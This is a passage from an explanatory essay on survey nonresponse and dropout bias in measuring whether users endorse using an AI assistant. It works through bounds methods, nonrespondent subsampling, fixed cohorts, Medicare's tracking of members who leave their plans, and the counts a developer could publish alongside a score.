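| Neither version | 932 | 58.6% | 53.7% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 60% | 55% |

Version A's survey includes people in the first two rows, while version B's includes only those in the first, which is why B's score is 8.6 points higher. Among people in the first row, endorsement is 1.3 points lower under B than under A, so a comparison restricted to them would at least get the direction of the difference right.

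It would also miss most of the harm. Of the 50 people who stop endorsing the assistant under version B, on average fewer than one is in the first row, because people who would answer a survey under either version are usually happy with both.

Statisticians have raised this objection in general terms. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* notes that an effect within a principal stratum concerns an unknown part of the population, which may be small or even empty, so the effect's role in decisions can be unclear. Nobody can see who belongs to the stratum, because each user gets only one version. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects*, which deals with psychological treatments delivered online, accepts that comparing two treatments among people who would complete both can be useful, but warns that identifying those people requires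 assumptions that no data can test.

### Bounds without assumptions

A developer can calculate the lowest and highest possible endorsement rates instead of guessing how the missing users would have answered. The lowest is the rate if none of them endorse their use of the assistant, and the highest is the rate if all of them do. This approach is associated with the economist Charles Manski.

Version B has 49.5 favorable answers from 1,000 people, and 943.75 people gave no answer. Its endorsement rate across all 1,000 is therefore between 49.5 / 1,000, or about 5 percent, and (49.5 + 943.75) / 1,000, or about 99 percent. For version A the range is 5.4 to 98.6 percent. The developer can conclude only that B's endorsement rate is between 94 points lower and 94 points higher than A's.

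The range for each version is as wide as the share of people who are missing, so the developer can narrow it by persuading a larger share to answer, but not by asking more people. If everyone who stayed replied to the survey, the range would be 54 to 72 percent for version A and 49.5 to 86.5 percent for version B. Because 550 people left, the difference (B minus A) could still be anything from −22.5 to +32.5 points. To prove a true fall of 5 points this way, the developer would need answers from more than 95 percent of the people assigned to each version, even if people's opinions had no effect on whether they answered.

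The developer can narrow the bounds by assuming that people who left are no more satisfied, on average, than people who stayed. If everyone who stayed answered, the upper limits would fall to 65.9 percent for A and 78.6 percent for B. The difference would then lie between −16.4 and +24.6 points, so the developer still couldn't tell which version is better. The assumption also fails if satisfied users are the ones who leave.

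### Lee's bounds

In 2009 the economist David Lee published much narrower bounds. According to *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023), he built on an idea from a 1995 paper by Joel Horowitz and Manski. Lee's bounds apply only to people who would answer under either version, and they require that changing the version either makes some people stop answering or makes some people start, but not both.

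In the example, fewer people answer under version B, so we assume that anyone who would answer under B would also answer under A. *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) explains that, under this assumption, all respondents in the group with fewer answers would answer under either version. This applies to all 56.25 of version B's respondents, 88 percent of whom endorse their use.

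Because assignment was random, version A's group should contain 56.25 such people too. They are mixed in with 11.75 others who answer only under A, and the developer can't tell which are which. It can still work out the two extreme cases:

- If all 11.75 of the others are non-endorsers, removing them leaves 54 endorsers among 56.25 people, or 96.0 percent.
- If all 11.75 are endorsers, removing them leaves 42.25 endorsers among 56.25 people, or 75.1 percent.

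Version B's 88 percent is 8.0 points below the first figure and 12.9 points above the second. Lee's bounds therefore put the effect of switching from A to B between −8.0 and +12.9 points for people who would answer under either version. That range includes the −1.3 points in the table. The developer can correctly conclude from it that B's lead of 8.6 points may come entirely from a change in who answers, but can't conclude which version is better. The bounds also leave out chance error, which is considerable. With only 56 answers, version B's figure alone could easily be 8 points too high or too low.

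The same calculation gives a rough idea of how much dropout could matter in the deactivation trial. The 14-day group had the higher completion rate, so Lee's method would remove the surplus, about 13.6 percent of that group's respondents. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, removing the loneliest 13.6 percent lowers the average by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and removing the least lonely raises it by as much. The reported effect was a tenth of a standard deviation. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would narrow the bounds, but they would have to shrink by more than half to exclude zero. The reported effect may still be right, but it depends on the assumption that answers were missing at random.

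Even Lee's assumption may not hold in that trial. It requires that everyone who would finish the study in the control group would also finish it in the 14-day group. The $80 gives most people a reason to stay, but someone who relies on ChatGPT for her job might manage one day without it and quit the study on the third day.

### When a version keeps some users and loses others

Product changes often violate Lee's assumption, because a change that suits one kind of user can annoy another. Suppose an update makes an assistant explain everything at length. Beginners like this and stay, while experts find it tedious and leave.

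In an invented example, each version is assigned to 500 beginners and 500 experts. In both versions, 80 percent of beginners and 40 percent of experts endorse their use, so the update changes no one's opinion. Everyone who stays answers the survey.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners who stay | 250 | 450 |
| Experts who stay | 450 | 250 |
| Total answers | 700 | 700 |
| Endorsement in the survey | 54.3% | 65.7% |

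Both versions get 700 answers, so there is no surplus for Lee's method to remove. The lower and upper bounds are therefore the same, and the developer concludes that the update raised endorsement by exactly 11.4 points among people who would answer either way, when the true effect is zero. Two groups of the same size can contain different people, so equal dropout rates are less reassuring than they appear, both here and in the AI trials that report them.

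If the developer has recorded who is a beginner, it can see that the response rate rose in one group and fell in the other, which proves the assumption false. It can then apply Lee's method to each group separately. The effect lies between −32 and +40 points among experts and between −16 and +20 among beginners. Averaging the two gives a range of −24 to +30 points, which is a much weaker result than 11.4 but includes the true effect.

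*Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) extends this idea by allowing the direction of the response to differ between people with different recorded characteristics. But *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* points out that even people with the same recorded characteristics may respond in different directions. For example, some experts may welcome longer explanations while others don't, and the developer may have no record of what distinguishes them.

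### Deciding what a departure is worth

A developer that finds these ranges too wide may choose a value for people who left. *Inconsistent Definitions for Intention-To-Treat in Relation to Missing Outcome Data*, a review of advice on medical trials, lists the usual choices. Analysts can assume that all the missing people had the outcome or that none did. They can assume the worst for one group and the best for the other, which for a yes-or-no question gives one end of Manski's bounds on the difference. They can also carry forward each person's last recorded value, which might be the last thumbs rating that person gave the assistant.

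The choice can determine which version wins. The next table again covers the case where everyone who stayed with version A or B answered the survey, so only the 180 people who left A and the 370 who left B are missing.

| Assumption about people who left | Version A | Version B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None endorse their use | 54.0% | 49.5% | −4.5 |
| Half endorse it | 63.0% | 68.0% | +5.0 |
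| They endorse it as often as those who stayed | 65.9% | 78.6% | +12.7 |
| All endorse it | 72.0% | 86.5% | +14.5 |

If the developer assumes the same endorsement rate among those who left each version, B scores higher than A once that rate passes about 24 percent. But a third of those who left A endorse their use, compared with 15 percent of those who left B, so no single rate is right for both. Counting every departure as disapproval comes close to the true difference of −5 points only because similar numbers of endorsers happened to leave each version, 60 from A and 55 from B.

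Part of the choice is a guess about what the people who left think, and a developer could learn some of this by contacting former users. But the developer also has to decide how much a departure should count, which can't be settled with better data. Someone who learned what she wanted from an assistant and then deleted it may be a success, while someone equally pleased who left for a competitor may count as a loss to the company. A developer that scores both as failures has made a judgment about what its product is for, and it should state that judgment before it sees which version of the assistant the scoring favors.

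The judgment also affects what the developer will build. If the score excludes people who leave, a version can score higher by driving away discontented users. If every departure counts as disapproval, driving them away no longer helps, but the developer can raise the score by keeping contented users who no longer need the assistant, for example by making the subscription hard to cancel.

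## Taking the sample out of the product's control

Every correction so far has relied on an assumption about the 370 people who stopped using version B, because nobody asked them. A developer could ask them if it had a list of users that stays the same when people leave, and a way to reach those who ignore a pop-up or no longer open the app.

### A cohort fixed at first use

A fixed cohort is a list of people that a researcher draws up once and keeps unchanged, whatever those people do later. A developer could list everyone who first used its assistant in the first week of March, or a random sample of them, and survey the whole list in September, emailing those who have stopped using it. Everyone would have had the same six months to form an opinion. A survey shown when users cancel also reaches some of those who leave, but it reaches them when they are most irritated and misses anyone who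 stops opening the app without cancelling.

The list has to include people from their first use. If it started with people who had been active for a month, as in the Character.AI study, it would miss the people who quit soonest.

In the 1,000-user example, 55 of the 370 people who left version B endorse their use of it, or 14.9 percent. Among the 630 who stayed, 78.6 percent do. Weighting each figure by its share of the cohort gives the true rate:

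0.63 × 78.6 + 0.37 × 14.9 = 55.0

For version A, 60 of the 180 leavers endorse their use, so the same calculation gives 0.82 × 65.9 + 0.18 × 33.3, or 60 percent. Including the leavers removes B's apparent lead without a statistical model.

In practice, not all leavers will reply, so the table below assumes that the developer hears from everyone who stayed but only some of those who left. In the second row, 30 percent of the leavers who endorse their use reply, compared with 10 percent of the other leavers. The third row swaps those rates.

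| Which leavers reply | Version A | Version B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 60.0% | 55.0% | −5.0 |
| Mostly endorsers | 64.8% | 62.2% | −2.6 |
| Mostly non-endorsers | 56.6% | 51.5% | −5.0 |
| Nobody, so the score covers only stayers | 65.9% | 78.6% | +12.7 |

Even badly skewed replies rank the versions correctly. B would come out ahead only if endorsers among the leavers were more than about five times as likely to reply as non-endorsers. If the developer had the true figures for leavers but used the uncorrected survey for stayers, it would get 71.1 percent for A and 60.9 percent for B. These figures exaggerate A's lead but keep the versions in the right order.

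Chance is a bigger problem in a cohort this small. In the second row, only 48 of version B's leavers reply. The endorsement rate among 48 people can easily be 13 points off, which would move B's overall score by 5 points, as much as the true difference between the versions.

### Pursuing a random few of the silent

Survey statisticians have had a method for nonrespondents since 1946, when Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published an article now reprinted as Hansen and Hurwitz's *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (2004). Questionnaires sent by post are cheap, but many people ignore them. Interviewers are expensive, but most people will talk to them. Hansen and Hurwitz proposed posting questionnaires to a large sample, then drawing a random subsample of the people who had not replied and sending interviewers only to those. The result combines the two:

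estimate = share who replied × their average + share who didn't × average in the subsample

Version B's ordinary survey gets about 56 answers, 88 percent of them favorable. About 944 people don't answer, including those who left. Suppose the developer picks 100 of the 944 at random and keeps calling until all 100 have answered. On average, 53 will endorse their use. Weighting each group by its share of the 1,000 people gives an estimate of 0.056 × 88 + 0.944 × 53, or about 55 percent.

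Unlike weighting, following up with 100 nonrespondents doesn't require a theory of why people were silent, because the developer chose the 100 at random. But it does depend on those people answering. If 20 of them still refuse, they represent about 189 of all the nonrespondents, and the developer must again calculate bounds. Those bounds would be about 19 points wide instead of 94, which is still too wide to distinguish two versions that differ by 5 points. Even if everyone answered, the developer would need about 1,400 completed follow-ups for each version to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small.

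The US Census Bureau has used the method in its American Community Survey. NORC, a survey research organization, describes a design in which the Bureau writes to households in the first month, telephones those that haven't replied in the second, and then follows up with only a subsample of the rest. One reason to do this is to save money, and another is that drawing the subsample at random prevents follow-up staff from choosing whom to contact. They would otherwise pursue the households that seemed most likely to respond, as some response-propensity targeting does deliberately.

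*Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, by Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel, discusses business surveys in which staff make increasingly expensive efforts to reach large firms, while small firms get cheaper reminders and no personal contact. The small firms that answer have in effect volunteered, and Thompson and colleagues consider it debatable whether they are still a random sample. Much the same is true of users who answer a pop-up.

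### Paying some people at random

A developer that cannot reach everyone can still find out whether users who are reluctant to respond differ from willing ones. Airbnb's coupon experiment did this incidentally, since its purpose was to collect more reviews. In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) tested for the difference deliberately by randomly assigning incentives in a survey about work, which Statistics Norway carried out for them.

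Dutz and colleagues could also check the answer, which is rare, because Norway keeps administrative records on its whole population. They compared the employment situation of people who took part with that of people who did not, and found large differences that persisted after correcting for recorded characteristics. An analyst with only the survey data would not have seen these differences, but the randomized incentives did reveal substantial bias without the records. Existing methods for correcting that bias did poorly, giving either very wide ranges or estimates far from the truth. This was partly because incentives and reminders changed the mix of participants in opposite directions, so "reluctant" people were not all alike. Someone who never noticed the invitation needs a reminder, while someone who noticed it but didn't think it worth her time needs a payment.

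Suppose, for example, that a $10 payment raises the response rates in version A's survey from 10 to 20 percent among the remaining endorsers and from 5 to 15 percent among the remaining non-endorsers. If everyone got the offer, 108 endorsers and 42 non-endorsers would answer. The 82 extra answers would be 65.9 percent favorable, and the score would fall from 79.4 to 72 percent. If the payment changes who answers but not what they say, that drop proves that the unpaid survey was biased.

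Finding no difference between the paid and unpaid scores proves much less. If the payment instead doubled both rates, to 20 and 10 percent, both scores would be 79.4 percent, and the developer would see no sign that this was 13.5 points too high for the people who stayed. The test also needs a product with many users. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall from 79.4 to 72 percent, the developer would have to offer the payment to about 4,400 users and withhold it from as many others.

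### Recruiting outside the product

All these designs start from the developer's own list of users. A survey organization can instead use a general-population panel, a standing group of people it has recruited for other purposes, and ask them whether they have ever used the assistant, whether they still do, and whether they endorse having used it. It can then reach someone who deleted her account a year ago as easily as someone who used the assistant this morning.

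Surveying a panel gives less precise estimates. If 5 percent of a 10,000-person panel have tried a product, the survey gets at most 500 useful answers, with a margin of error of more than 4 points. People also forget products they used briefly, so those who left soonest may still be missing because they answer "never" when asked if they have used the product. And panel members don't know which version of an assistant they were given, so a panel can check the level of a developer's score but can't help the developer choose between two versions.

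People drop out of panels too, as the Character.AI study showed, but this does less harm than people quitting the product if their reasons for leaving the panel are unrelated to the assistant. A developer also can't raise its score through product changes that make people leave a panel run by someone else.

### Medicare's count of people who leave

American health insurance offers a precedent for paying companies partly based on a satisfaction survey while also counting the people who leave. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers to cover people on Medicare, the federal health program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, rates the insurers' contracts from one to five stars. Its *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026) explains that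 these ratings determine bonus payments.

Several of the measures behind the stars come from surveys of current members, so an insurer, like version B's developer, could gain if its unhappiest members left. But CMS also counts departures. Its *2027 Star Ratings Measures and Weights* gives "Members Choosing to Leave the Plan" a weight of 2, the same as members' overall rating of their plan.

CMS surveys people who leave their plans separately. CMS's *Supporting Statement, Part A* (2024) reports that 6.1 million people left their Medicare health or drug contracts voluntarily in 2022. The agency's contractor samples about 160,000 people a year, drawn at random each month from a file of everyone who has just left. The first questionnaire goes out about four weeks after someone leaves, and a second follows if necessary. Only 22.1 percent of those leaving Medicare Advantage contracts reply. CMS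 doesn't pay people to respond, and it can't easily use email because it has no email addresses for most people in Medicare. The survey costs about $2 million a year, or roughly $55 for each of the 36,000 responses CMS expects.

An AI developer could copy the way CMS divides the work. The agency holds the list of people who left their plans, draws the sample and publishes the results, so an insurer can't choose which former members to ask. According to CMS's *Medicare Advantage and Prescription Drug Plan Disenrollment Reasons Survey*, insurers use the answers to find what they need to improve. One insurer told the agency that it already surveyed its own former members and valued the official survey mainly for showing how it compared with competitors.

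The questionnaire asks why people left, for instance because premiums rose or the plan didn't cover their doctor. It doesn't produce a rating that CMS could average with current members' ratings, as the developer did with the ratings from version B's leavers and stayers. This survey also misses nearly four in five of the people who leave Medicare Advantage, because they don't answer it.

### Who left the insurers

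A leaving rate alone does not show who is leaving. In *Medicare Advantage* (2017), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the 126 contracts where the share of members leaving in 2014 was above the median of 10.6 percent. It compared people in poor health, whose expected medical costs were at least twice the average, with everyone else.

In 35 of the 126 contracts, the odds of leaving were more than 25 percent higher for people in poor health. The average difference in those 35 was 47 percent, and in one contract it was 126 percent. People also gave different reasons for leaving them:

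| Reason given by people who left | 35 contracts that lost more sick members | Other 91 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred doctor or hospital not covered | 41% | 25% |
| Problems getting needed care | 27% | 16% |
| Cost | 18% | 28% |

These members' experience matters most in judging a health insurer, and a survey of the remaining members would have undercounted them. Members in their last year of life also leave more often. In 2021 GAO reported that they switched to traditional Medicare at more than twice the rate of other members.

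But the loss of sick members did not give these insurers high scores. On measures of members' experience with their health plan, only 18 percent of the 35 contracts did better than the median, compared with 42 percent of the other 91. Healthy members may have been unhappy too. Members are also generally tied to a plan for a year, so many who wanted to leave may still have been enrolled when the survey came, whereas users of an AI assistant can leave at any time. The Medicare figures show that departures can be concentrated among the people a product serves worst, but not that these departures raise its score.

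People don't always leave because they are dissatisfied. GAO notes that they may leave because a competitor offers lower premiums, and 84 percent of those who left the high-turnover contracts moved to another Medicare Advantage contract. GAO therefore recommended that CMS routinely examine who leaves and why, not just how many. The recommendation is now closed because, according to GAO, CMS has carried out such an analysis and said it would repeat it every year.

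CMS will nonetheless drop the leaving measure from the 2029 star ratings, according to PQA's *Medicare Program; Contract Year 2027 and Certain Contract Year 2026 Policy* (2026), a summary of the new rules by an association concerned with the quality of medication use. The agency will still publish the measure. CMS says the measures it is removing either duplicate others or no longer distinguish between insurers, because nearly all insurers score highly. That is hard to reconcile with its own figures for 2022, when leaving rates in Medicare Advantage ranged from under 1 percent to 60 percent. Members' overall rating of their plan is not on the list of removals, so from 2029 an insurer's bonus will still depend on what its current members say, but no longer directly on how many have left.

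Insurers also challenge the measures in court because bonuses are at stake. Elevance Health's *Plaintiffs Reply re Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asks a federal court in Georgia to have the company's 2026 ratings recalculated. It cites the same court's ruling in May that CMS had unlawfully used 20 measures to rate a competitor, Clover.

### Whom AI developers ask

No agency keeps a list of people who have stopped using an AI assistant, so what the public learns about them depends on the developers. Many of the feedback systems described so far, including Claude Code's session rating and the wellbeing poll OpenAI announced for Sora, reach people while they are using the product.

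Anthropic has also run two much larger studies in which Claude interviewed people. In 2025, Anthropic recruited 1,250 professionals through outside platforms where people do paid tasks, and Claude interviewed them about AI at work. That December, Anthropic invited Claude users to be interviewed on Claude's website about how they used AI and what they hoped for and feared from it. Nearly 81,000 took part within a week, and Anthropic published the results in 2026.

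Neither study was an endorsement survey, and both were useful for their purpose of collecting a wide range of experiences. But their sampling frames affected whom they could reach. The smaller study could include people who had tried Claude and dropped it, or had never used it. The larger one drew on people who still visited Claude's website or followed news about Claude, and who were willing to spend time talking to Claude about AI. It was unlikely to include someone who had decided in October to stop relying on chatbots.

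Even 81,000 interviews can't make up for the people missing from the sample. To judge how well the interviews represent Claude's users, a reader would want to know how many people saw the invitation, and how often they used Claude compared with those who accepted. Extending the findings to everyone who had tried Claude would also require interviews with people who had stopped using it.

### Costs, consent and contact details

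At CMS's price of about $55 an answer, 1,400 follow-ups for each of two versions would cost around $150,000. Persistent telephone calls would cost more than CMS's two mailings. A large developer can afford that before a major release but not for every small change it tests. It could use cheap surveys for routine decisions and run the expensive one a few times a year to check how far off the cheap ones are.

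Contact details go out of date. A student loses her university address when she graduates, and an employee loses hers when she changes jobs, which may also be why she stopped using the assistant. CMS surveys people soon after they leave because delay lowers the response rate and people forget their reasons. But an endorsement survey is supposed to give people time to reflect. A developer could send leavers a short message after a month, mainly to confirm an address and ask why they left, then ask the whole cohort the endorsement question on the planned date.

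Some people leave because they don't want to hear from the company again. A user who deletes her account expects the developer to delete her data, and in some countries she has a legal right to insist on it. She wouldn't welcome an email six months later asking whether she regrets using the assistant. The fairest time to ask permission to survey her is at sign-up, before she has an opinion of the product. The developer could give her a clear choice to receive one survey later, store her email address apart from her conversations, and delete it after the survey. If her employer provides the assistant, the employer may have to agree too.

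People who refuse permission will also be missing from the survey, but they refuse before the assistant has pleased or disappointed them, so later versions can't affect who refuses. An outside research organization could hold the list and draw the sample, as CMS's contractor does. The product team would then see the totals without knowing who was in the cohort, so it couldn't treat those users better than others.

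### Who joins in the first place

A fixed cohort prevents a developer from raising its score by losing users, but the developer still influences who starts using the assistant. Suppose version A's sign-up page put off half of the 400 people who would not have endorsed their use. The cohort would then have 600 endorsers among 800 people, and the score would rise from 60 to 75 percent with no change to the assistant.

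The score is the same however the page turned the 200 people away, but whether that is a trick depends on how it did so. If the page accurately described the assistant as poor at legal research, it spared them a disappointment. But it may have turned away people whom a better product could have served if it required a credit card or loaded badly on old phones.

Random assignment after sign-up protects comparisons between versions, but not comparisons between yearly cohorts or between companies. For those other comparisons, a developer can report how many people started signing up and how many finished, and an outside panel can show who never tried the product and why.

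### The counts behind a published score

Medical journals already ask for the kind of information a reader needs here. The main reporting guideline for randomized trials calls for a diagram of how many people entered, received each treatment, dropped out and were included in the analysis. A developer that publishes an endorsement score could give the equivalent counts, separately for each version it compares:

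- how many people started using the product in a stated period, and what counted as use
- how many of them were still using it when the survey began
- how many the developer could not or did not contact, including those who had opted out, deleted their accounts or changed address
- how many it asked, how it chose them, and how long after first use
- how many answered and how many of the answers were favorable, with stayers and leavers counted separately
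- the score before and after any weighting, and the records used to calculate the weights

For version B, the developer could truthfully announce that 88 percent of the users it surveyed endorse their use of the assistant. If it included the counts, it would also report that 1,000 people started, that it surveyed the 630 who stayed but none of the 370 who left, and that 56 people answered, about 50 of them favorably. A reader could then work out that the true figure for all 1,000 might be anything from 5 to 99 percent, and that version A, with a lower score, had kept 190 more of its users.
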